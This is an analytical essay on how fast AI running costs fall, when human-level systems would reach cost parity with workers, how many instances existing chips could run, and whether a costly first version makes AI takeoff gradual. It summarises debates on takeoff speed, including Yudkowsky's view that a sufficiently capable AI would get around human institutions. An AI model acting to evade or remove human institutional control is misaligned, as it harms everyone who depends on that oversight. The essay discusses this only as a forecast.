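Progress looks slower when measured by energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models on three fixed hardware platforms and found no detectable trend over time in the energy they used per benchmark point. Newer models scored higher, but those that reasoned before answering generally used more energy too. The most efficient models improved 5- to 32-fold over the oldest ones tested, depending on the platform. Average energy per point also understates progress at a fixed score, because each extra point is usually harder to gain than the last.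 Even so, the result suggests that efficiency gains depend on choosing the right model and do not come with every new release.

### How long a high price would last

Denain estimates very roughly that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. If the first AI able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model charged $50,000 for the job, a 10-fold annual fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. After two years, the price would be $2,000 at the 5-fold rate and about $300 at Roodman's average rate. If a human developer charged $5,000, the AI would cost more than the human for about the first 11 to 17 months, depending on the rate.

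Denain gives several reasons why the price decline might slow. A model below some minimum size probably cannot be a good general agent, however well developers distil it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. They do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how quickly real work becomes cheaper.

A cheaper model can replace an expensive one for some tasks but not others. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier and cost five times as much per token. In OpenAI's published results, Luna scored higher on only 9 of 23 benchmarks, but these included 7 of the 10 that tested agentic and professional work. On a test of recall from long contexts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, so a firm that needed an AI to remember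 months of correspondence could not have replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna.

Benchmarks also leave out some of the costs of finished work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed to retries, checking software and the person who approves the result, and expected the price of completed, checkable work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. In the $50,000 example, a developer who spent ten hours checking the result at $100 an hour would add $1,000, which is twice what the AI would cost after two years at Denain's faster rate.

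### Steps between releases

In Zhu's monthly data, much of the price decline happens in steps, which an annual average smooths out. Half of the index's fall over 18 months came in February and September 2025. The main new models were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Models already on sale hardly changed in price during those months.

Zhu found no clear fall in price from January to July 2026. But CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, using Artificial Analysis' costs per task, estimated in August 2026 that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The lowest price of a task may have kept falling while the average price of a token did not.

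Individual releases in 2026 cut the price in large steps. The table compares each new model with an earlier one of similar ability, using figures from Kaliaperumal and Artificial Analysis.

| New model | Earlier model | Time between releases | Performance of new model | Price relative to earlier model |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | 8 days | 1 point lower | about 33% per task |
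| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 | 11 weeks | better on 9 of 23 benchmarks | 20% per token |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | about 3 weeks | 1 point lower | 22% per task |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | about 10 weeks | equal | about 15% per task |

The last figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol had already cut the cost of near-Astra performance from $3.26 to $0.72 a task by the end of September, so most of the fall over those ten weeks came in the first three. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in between.

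Competition from rival companies can also cause sudden price drops. Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 cost about $0.028 a task, while several models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. Companies sometimes suddenly cut the prices of existing models too. OpenAI launched Luna in July at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and by late September it was charging $0.20 and $1.20.

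Steps of this size could make an AI cheaper than a person for a given job in a day. Suppose an AI does a job for $400 an hour and a person charges $100. A new model that costs 22% as much, as GPT-6.1 Sol does compared with Astra, would do it for $88. If the price instead fell steadily by 13-fold a year, the same drop would take about seven months. A higher starting price would give more warning. A system that began at 1,000 times the human cost would need four or five such steps to reach parity, while one that began at four times would need only one.

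A cheaper model might not be good enough for the whole job. GPT-6.2 Sol equalled GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, but it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index, mainly because it left out key facts more often on one of the component tests. An employer who needed those facts might have to keep paying for the more expensive model until a later release fixed the problem.

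## How many more instances would run as the price falls?

A tenfold fall in the price of an AI system need not lead to ten times as many running instances, because part of the fall may come from lower profit margins. The number of instances could also multiply within weeks at a constant price if chip owners switched their chips from other work to running the system.

### Hardware, share and efficiency

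As a simplification that comes from no published model, the number of instances is the product of three quantities:

instances = H × s × k

The number of instances is H × s × k, where H is the total amount of AI hardware, s is the share of it that runs human-level systems, and k is the number of instances that one unit of hardware can run. If the world has 10 million AI chips, 5% of them run human-level systems, and each instance needs ten chips, the number of instances is 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50,000.

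H grows as factories make chips and builders finish data centres. Efficiency, k, grows as developers find ways to do the same work with less computing. Both usually change gradually, although a new model can raise k suddenly.

The share can change much faster, because a cloud company can load a different model onto chips that are already running. While human-level AI costs more than people, most chips earn more by training models, answering chatbot questions or running cheaper agents. When the costs become equal, human-level work may become the most profitable use for many of these chips at about the same time. The deployment overhang is the amount by which s can rise.

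The overhang is limited because a system cannot occupy more than 100% of the hardware. A system that occupies 5% at parity can expand at most 20-fold by displacing other work, and one that already occupies 40% can expand at most 2.5-fold. A jump in deployment is therefore more likely if few people use the system while it is expensive to run.

### A worked example

Suppose the first human-level system costs $2,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, while a professional costs $100. The system's price would have to fall 20-fold to match the professional's rate. That would take about 22 months if the price fell 5-fold a year, 14 months at 13-fold and 8 months at 75-fold. Roodman measured the 75-fold rate just after a model first reaches a given score. If the decline started at that rate and then slowed as he found, it would take about ten months.

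Cheaper chips and thinner margins would account for part of the fall in price, so by then the same chips would be running fewer than 20 times as many instances. Suppose efficiency triples every year and computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. The first rate is close to the 3.2-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for open-weight models, and the second is the recent rate according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table shows how much the number of instances could grow before parity if the share stayed the same.

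| Annual fall in price | Time to parity | Growth on the same chips | Growth including new chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5-fold | 22 months | 7.7-fold | 46-fold |
| 13-fold | 14 months | 3.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 75-fold | 8 months | 2.1-fold | 4.2-fold |

A faster fall in price leaves less time to build chips and improve software, so fewer instances can run on the day of parity. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because a 75-fold annual fall would be hard to achieve without unusually fast gains in efficiency. Even so, a reader relying on a price chart alone would badly overestimate how many more instances the existing chips could run.

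If the 50,000 instances from above are running when the system reaches parity, running them nonstop at $100 an hour costs about $44 billion a year. At the original price of $2,000 an hour, the same money would have paid for only 2,500. Over the year after parity, a tripling of efficiency would raise 50,000 instances to 150,000 on the same chips, or to 390,000 if hardware also grew 2.6-fold. Raising the share from 5% to 50% would add another factor of ten, for a total of 3.9 million.

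Efficiency and hardware together increase the number of instances by a factor of 7.8, but only over the whole year. If the share rose from 5% to 50% within a month of parity, the number of instances would go from 50,000 to about 590,000 in that month, compared with 59,000 if the share stayed at 5%.

### Jobs that switch at different times

Suppose the jobs that the system can do pay between $25 and $200 an hour, instead of a uniform $100, and need the same computing for each hour of work. If running costs fell 13-fold a year, the system would become cheaper than the lowest-paid workers about ten months after it became cheaper than the highest-paid. The gap would be almost 16 months at 5-fold a year and under six months at 75-fold. Differences in pay alone would therefore spread the switch over only months.

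Differences in computing needs could spread deployment out further. If the most demanding job needed 100 times as much computing per hour as the least demanding, and wages still varied eightfold, the starting price of running the AI relative to wages could differ up to 800-fold between jobs. With an 800-fold difference, the last job would reach parity with wages about 2.6 years after the first if prices fell 13-fold a year, and more than four years after if they fell 5-fold a year.

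A single release can take many jobs past parity together. If jobs were spread evenly along a logarithmic scale of relative cost, a 4.5-fold price cut, like the one from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, could take nearly three quarters of them past parity in the case where only wages differ, and less than a quarter in the 800-fold case. Jobs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. For example, accountants at a thousand firms who use the same software and earn similar salaries would probably all reach parity with the same release.

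A task can also be worth more than the wage of the person who normally does it. A shop whose website fails on the busiest night of the year might pay $2,000 for an hour of expert programming if no programmer is awake. Uses like this would start while the AI was still expensive to run, raising its share of the hardware early. If they already filled 20% of the hardware at parity, displacing the hardware's other work could add only another factor of five.

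### How quickly the hardware can grow

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but the pace has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

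A sudden rise in demand at cost parity could not speed up AI chip production much in the short run. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, measured by value. Chipmakers could therefore take hardly any more from other industries and would need new production lines.

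There were also few idle chips in 2026. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in the spring that all three large makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their supply for the year. Amazon had nearly sold out access to its Trainium2 chips, and customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was due the following year. The price of renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen by about 30% since November as customers who could not get newer chips rented old ones.

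If human-level AI reached parity in such a market, the extra instances would have to run on chips that were already in use. The number of instances could still rise quickly, but other users would lose access to those chips.

### How many instances a chip can run

The number of instances per chip depends on how fast each one must run. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two MLCommons benchmark results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests running at once, each user received about 161 tokens a second. With 1,536, each received about 32, but total output was 61 times higher. One operator might count five instances and another 1,536 on the same type of system, so comparing counts requires setting a minimum speed per instance.

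AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures k this way. It replays real coding sessions to find how many agents a system can run at once while each still meets speed targets. It reports the result as agents per megawatt, which is useful if electricity is scarcer than chips.

Context length matters even more than speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 could generate on the world's GB200 and GB300 chips. There were about 3.4 million of these Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

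Epoch AI models a rack of 72 GPUs that handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The arithmetic for the whole batch takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds. Moving data in and out of memory takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The 869 milliseconds is the time to read the model's weights 1,000 times, once for each output token. The rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two.

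Below about 869 requests, memory is slower than arithmetic, and adding requests takes little extra time. Above that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding requests slows them all down without raising total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 requests.

Epoch AI then adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs and allowed for speculative decoding. Its estimates assume that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing total output by 35 gives the largest number of instances that could run at once.

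| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

An instance here is a stream of text from Kimi K2.6, which was well behind the best models even in May 2026, so these are not counts of human-level workers. But long inputs would reduce k for human-level systems too. Here, making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of instances about 40-fold.

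Better handling of context could raise k quickly. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, which leaves out any saving from stored context. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, against 1.4 trillion for people. It also reports that agents are mostly rereading text.

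WEKA, which sells data storage, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested how much computing this rereading wastes by running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on an eight-GPU machine with 512 active coding sessions. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the work of reading input repeated work from earlier in the session. Nexithon Technologies reports that after the companies added a shared store for context, the machine produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour. Both companies have a commercial interest in such systems, but the test used the same GPUs and model throughout, so a gain of this size could arrive in one upgrade.

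New chips have also improved more at running AI agents than at arithmetic. Li's short analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index holds the workload fixed, according to Nexithon Technologies. On the agent workloads it covers, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, but can do only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

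The 4.6-fold growth already includes the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic capacity, so multiplying the two would count the same chips twice. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from how well the newer hardware suits this kind of work. The worked example should therefore use 4.6 instead of 2.6, which gives 690,000 instances after a year rather than 390,000, with the share still at 5%. That may be slightly too high, because the assumed tripling of efficiency could already include some of the benefit of better memory.

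### Taking chips from other work

A share of 5% at parity is plausible for a new system. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI account for about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026. They need some of it for training and research. The trade news site Forkast reports that inference makes up 47% of AI workloads. If the two companies had a third of the world's hardware, used 47% of it for inference, and devoted a third of that inference to the new system, its share would be about 5%.

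The share could rise if AI companies outbid other users for chips. Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company earning that much can outbid any user who would make less from the same chips, so he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing within a few years. A human-level system that had just become cheaper than professionals might earn even more per megawatt, at least until competitors matched it.

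But outbidding other users would raise chip rents and therefore the AI's running cost, which could delay parity for lower-paid jobs. Customers who have reserved chips also do not have to give them up, although they might resell them at the right price. The share might therefore take months to rise, as contracts end and companies find new uses for their capacity.

A developer can run more copies of an AI by reassigning chips it already owns, without bidding for more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. That is as much thinking time as 50 million copies would have at human speed. If the company raised the share to 60%, it could run ten million copies.

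The scenario uses these copies for research inside the company. People outside would see no price cut or new product, even though the number of instances had risen sharply. Dylan Patel thinks leading labs are already shifting compute from inference to research and development. Customer usage data could therefore miss part of a jump in deployment.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents near-future chips could run. They count one continuously running session of a model, such as those behind Claude Code, as one agent. Memory limits chip production, so they start from actual and projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027. They calculate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs could be built with this memory, then multiply by the number of agents each GPU could run.

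The estimate for leading models is about 30 million to 170 million agents. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so the agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low estimate exceeds their total working time.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 million to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same hardware. A firm that found DeepSeek's model good enough for a job could run at least 30 times as many agents as with Fable 5. If a small model that could replace a large one arrived during a costly period, it would have a similar effect on k.

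These are estimates of capacity, not forecasts of use. They assume that all of the hardware runs agents (s = 100%). Li and Bye note that slow construction of data centres could delay some of that hardware. An hour of an agent's time is also not equal to an hour of a professional's, because an agent works much faster than a person but the quality of its work varies.

Human-level AI might be scarce at first, even on hardware that could run more of today's leading agents than the United States has knowledge workers. If the first human-level system needed 100 times as much computing as those agents, as in Ord's example of inference scaling, the same chips could run between 300,000 and 1.7 million instances. A 5% share of the chips could run 15,000 to 85,000, a range that includes the 50,000 in the worked example, and a 50% share could run 150,000 to 850,000.

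### Shortage or glut

More instances will run only if someone wants to pay for them. Elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price cut would raise use about threefold. With an elasticity of 1, use would rise tenfold and total spending would stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise about 32-fold and total spending would increase.

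Recent growth in AI use is consistent with a strong response to falling prices. According to Epoch AI, the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers. Li and Bye estimate that leading developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold a year. So total spending has risen while the price of a given level of performance has fallen. But models also improved, and many customers bought AI because it could do something new. We cannot infer an elasticity from these totals because they combine the effects of lower prices and better products.

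Epoch AI's work on the compute crunch covers software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, plus the input they require. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If input was 25 times as long as output, that is roughly one million output tokens per person per day.

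There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all those daily users used AI as heavily as people do at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips could supply an eighth of the upper figure at the longest context length and five times that figure at the shortest.

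Supply for a fixed model and context length was growing about 3.4-fold a year. If demand grew tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. Anthropic had already cut quotas at peak hours. In a shortage, the price of tokens from large models would rise. Everyday users would move to smaller models, while programmers and others with valuable work would keep using the large ones.

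By October, Li and Bye were also considering the opposite problem, that there might be too little paid demand to use the available compute. If 20% of the compute in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if developers' revenue grew fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Serving that much demand at current prices would take about 4% to 8% of the hardware, and the rest would have to go to research, training or other uses, or stand idle.

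The two forecasts differ partly because one counts tokens and the other counts dollars. Tokens can grow tenfold while revenue grows fivefold if the average price per token halves. The October estimate also depends on chips that nobody had yet installed. Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's article, pointed out that prices have been falling by about half every quarter, so today's prices are a poor guide to 2027. At that rate, customers would have to double their purchases every quarter to keep their spending constant.

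At parity, a human-level system could meet either a glut or a shortage of chips. In a glut, developers would have idle chips ready to run it, and the share could rise without displacing anyone. In a shortage, competition among customers for the available instances would stop the price from falling for a while, even if the running cost kept falling.

The worked example shows how long such a shortage might last. At parity, all the world's hardware could run one million instances. Suppose the system could replace 10 million professionals who each work 40 hours a week. Doing their work would take about 2.4 million instances running nonstop, more than twice as many as the hardware could run. Employers would bid for the scarce instances, keeping the price close to the professionals' wage of $100 an hour.

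At the growth rates in the example, however, capacity rises 7.8-fold a year. The hardware could support 2.4 million instances after about five months if every chip ran the system, or after about nine months if half of them did. A chip shortage would therefore spread this switch over most of a year. The switch would take much longer only if hardware or efficiency grew more slowly, or if many more jobs became profitable to automate at the same time.

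### Brakes other than price

Employers need time to put cheap AI to work. They have to give it access to records, connect it to their software, decide who is liable for its mistakes and train someone to check its work. In a July 2026 survey of more than 1,400 senior IT leaders for Google Cloud, 83% said their existing infrastructure could not support agents in regular business use, according to Forkast. Google Cloud sells such infrastructure, so it has an interest in a high figure. But the problem is credible, because a single request to an agent can trigger hundreds of actions across systems built for people.

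These delays may soon matter more than the supply of chips. Suppose employers in the example moved 20% of the 10 million jobs to AI in the first year after parity. That work would need about 480,000 instances, less than half of what the hardware could run on the day of parity. By the end of the year the hardware could support 7.8 million, more than three times what all 10 million jobs would need. From then on, the pace of deployment would depend on how quickly firms reorganised, and further price cuts would make little difference.

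The overhang remains while adoption is slow, and firms could still close it quickly if a software company found an easy way to install the system. Firms that already run weaker agents would need the least preparation, since they have set up access and checks and may only need to choose a different model from a menu.

AI companies are in the best position to run more instances quickly, since they know the systems well and control their own chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow eightfold in three months. This growth cannot continue for long, and it may partly reflect better models. But it is far faster than the growth in hardware, so OpenAI must have achieved much of it by giving its researchers a larger share of its computing or by getting more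 out of each chip.

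## Would a costly first version make takeoff gradual?

A surge in the number of human-level instances would be less of a shock if earlier systems had already changed the economy. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that they will have. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as the better one would.

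### Worse can mean more expensive

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He defended this prediction in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects a far more sudden takeoff. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano puts current growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in about 20 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would mean growth about five times faster than people are used to. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

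He argues partly on financial grounds that if a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and to profit from it in the meantime.

The worse version can be just as intelligent. Christiano expects developers to want universality, roughly the ability to learn any kind of intellectual work, enough to accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. In the debate he adds that almost any task takes a lot of computing when a machine first does it, and less as the technology improves. A human-level AI that costs $2,000 an hour fits this pattern well, because it is an early version of the $20-an-hour system and is worse only in price.

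But a high price reduces a system's effect much more than slightly lower intelligence would. The 50,000 instances in the worked example would work as many hours as about 210,000 full-time employees, far too few to affect world output. An expensive human-level AI could show people what was coming, but it could not produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. Cheaper systems would have to do that, either weaker models or later versions of the same one.

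### From a high price to a gradual takeoff

For a costly first version to make takeoff gradual, several things have to go right in order:

- Buyers use the system first where it is worth most.
- People outside the developer and its first customers find out what it can do.
- Investors, firms and governments adjust while the system is still rare.
- Each later price cut adds only a limited set of uses.

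The system may be worth most to its own developer. Running 100 instances nonstop at $2,000 an hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year, which a large AI company might gladly pay to speed up its own research. It would not have to sell access. Outsiders might notice the electricity use, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. The high price would still reduce the system's initial impact, as Ord argues, but the public would learn nothing from the delay.

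Developers have sometimes shown off expensive systems early. For example, OpenAI let ARC Prize publish o3's results when the model cost hundreds of times as much as a person. A company might do this to attract investment, or might keep its system private because it fears regulation or giving its rivals ideas.

Even a public demonstration helps only if people have time to respond. At Roodman's average rate of price decline, a system that starts at ten times human cost reaches parity in 11 months. A legislature might hold hearings and draft a bill in that time, but it would struggle to set up a regulator or retrain a workforce. A system that starts at 1,000 times human cost would take nearly three years to reach parity.

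Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would use the time well, citing Covid-19. He complains that by September 2021 rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed and were not rushing to build more factories, while the US drug regulator kept to its usual pace. One pandemic is limited evidence about AI, but it shows that much of government can carry on as usual during a visible and damaging emergency.

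Investors would probably respond faster than governments. They would fund better chips and more research, which would bring the price down sooner. A striking demonstration of an expensive system could therefore warn people about such systems and also shorten the period when they are expensive.

The last condition depends on how the first price compares with wages. Suppose the first system costs $120 an hour and most of the jobs it can do pay between $70 and $110. Almost nobody uses it at first, and then a single halving of the price makes it cheaper than nearly all of those workers. This is the most extreme form of the bunching of jobs at cost parity. If the first price were $2,000 an hour, deployment could grow in many smaller steps as the price fell, provided that some work was worth $1,000 an hour, some $500, and so on.

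Christiano describes a case in which his argument would fail. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. He doesn't mention price, but a price that nobody will pay is arguably such a reason, because it keeps a capable system out of use until the price falls. His argument implies a gradual takeoff only if some people find the system worth using throughout the costly period.

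### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with most of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. He points out that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing useful work. AI developers do select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more steadily in AI than it did among primates. Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either, yet a fairly small genetic change to an ape produced an animal that could build them. This suggests that small changes to an AI's design might also bring a wide range of new abilities.

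This objection has less force against an expensive human-level AI than against a weak one. The expensive system already has the abilities, so it doesn't need a missing insight that would suddenly make it general. But it still has to become cheap to run, which might require a new insight.

Yudkowsky's other analogy is a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If it is 0.999, the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, each initial neutron has about 22,000 descendants after 10,000 generations. The physicists who built the first reactor had an almost critical reactor an hour before it became critical, but that was of little use as a warning.

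Cost parity with human workers could act as a threshold of this kind. An employer who pays $100 an hour has little reason to use an AI that costs $101, but would save money on every hour of work if the AI cost $99. The analogy is weaker when jobs differ in pay and in the computing they need, because the economy then has thousands of small thresholds instead of one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether governments and firms would let the precursors have much effect. Yudkowsky expects that they would not. He argues that companies could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent far longer getting permission to sell it, so a faster design tool would change little. He expects world output to stay on its normal trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around human institutions, and then expects the world to end within seconds. Christiano answers that there is plenty to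 improve in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that it would be odd if every country in the world refused to build them.

If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, the costly period would do little to spread out deployment. The price would fall past one threshold after another while rules and habits kept the system out of most workplaces. But such rules would also slow deployment after parity, so they would lead to an abrupt takeoff only if something removed them all at once. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would remove them.

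His remaining objection is that important inventions often come from outside the well-funded part of a field. The Wright brothers built the first successful aeroplane for a tiny fraction of what the world spent on transport research. Somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to powerful AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

Christiano thinks a sudden jump in progress becomes less likely as spending rises, because well-funded teams will already have made the easy improvements. He thinks DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo outperformed its predecessors by so much because a large laboratory had entered a field in which single programmers had held the records. Even so, he estimates that AlphaGo's jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single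 year.

Recent competition supports Christiano on this point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Claude Fable 5 eight days after Fable 5's release. A lab with a breakthrough no other lab was close to would have kept its lead longer.

A sudden gain in efficiency would be harder to reconcile with Christiano's view, and would also do more to shorten a costly period. Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) later discussed EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, would straightforwardly refute Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the problem. EfficientZero reduced the amount of training data needed, not running costs, but a comparable leap in inference efficiency could end a costly period within weeks.

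Large discontinuities in technology seem to be uncommon. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a low base rate for them, but it excludes cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time, since this happens once with every new technology. The number of human-level AI instances would also rise from zero, so the low base rate is better evidence about AI's capability and price than about how quickly the first thousand instances would become a million.

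Steady progress so far does little to settle the wider disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, since both would predict it at this stage. In a comment on the debate, Yudkowsky describes his own forecast as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth all the way to the end. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI, science or technology, but the two had trouble finding one that they disagreed on and that would be settled in time.

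### Davidson's model: continuous and fast

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between two milestones. The first is AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and the second is AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the changes needed within a year. Reaching either milestone also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone doing those tasks, so a human-level AI that only a few customers could run would not count.

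Davidson measures the distance between the milestones in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

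effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three multiply together, moderate growth in each produces fast growth overall. Davidson estimates that with human effort alone, the total grows roughly threefold a year on average, or about half a factor of ten. At that rate, growing by four factors of ten takes about eight years.

AI shortens this by helping with the research. If AI does half the tasks in a research project, the researchers can concentrate on the other half, and the project gets at least twice as much done. Faster research leads to better AI, which takes over more tasks. This brings Davidson's best guess down to about five years. When he runs thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the median is about three years.

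| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulations, main assumptions | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, human-level AI easier to train | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgment | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

This model has hardly any period when human-level AI is costly to run. Davidson finds that a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely holds back automation, because training requires so much more. His central assumptions are that, with 2020 algorithms, training human-level AI takes 10³⁶ operations and running one instance takes 10¹⁶ operations a second. Completing the training in 10 million seconds, just under four months, requires hardware that performs 10²⁹ operations a second. That hardware could then run 10²⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ instances, which matches Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion.

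The result depends on training taking an extremely large amount of computing. If it took only 10²⁸ operations, the same calculation would give 100,000 copies. If each copy also needed 100 times as much computing to reach human level, as in Ord's example of inference scaling, there would be 1,000. Davidson acknowledges that if training takes fewer than 10²⁸ operations, developers might be unable to run enough copies to speed up research much. A period of high running costs is therefore most likely if human-level AI is easy to train, and in that case his model also predicts a faster takeoff.

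Davidson considers an expensive first version, which developers with spare computing power could build by training a smaller model and letting it think for longer. In his example, a training run 100 times too small for human-level AI produces a model that can do the work of one billion human-level instances, but only with enough computing power to run 100 billion ordinary ones. Each hour of work therefore costs 100 times as much as it would with a fully trained model. Including this trade-off in his takeoff model brings full automation forward by about five years.

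So the expensive version would arrive years before the cheap one could, and would not delay it. This supports Christiano's idea that the worse version comes first. But a billion human-level workers would not be scarce, even at 100 times the normal computing cost. Hardware this abundant would remove the protection that high running costs are supposed to provide.

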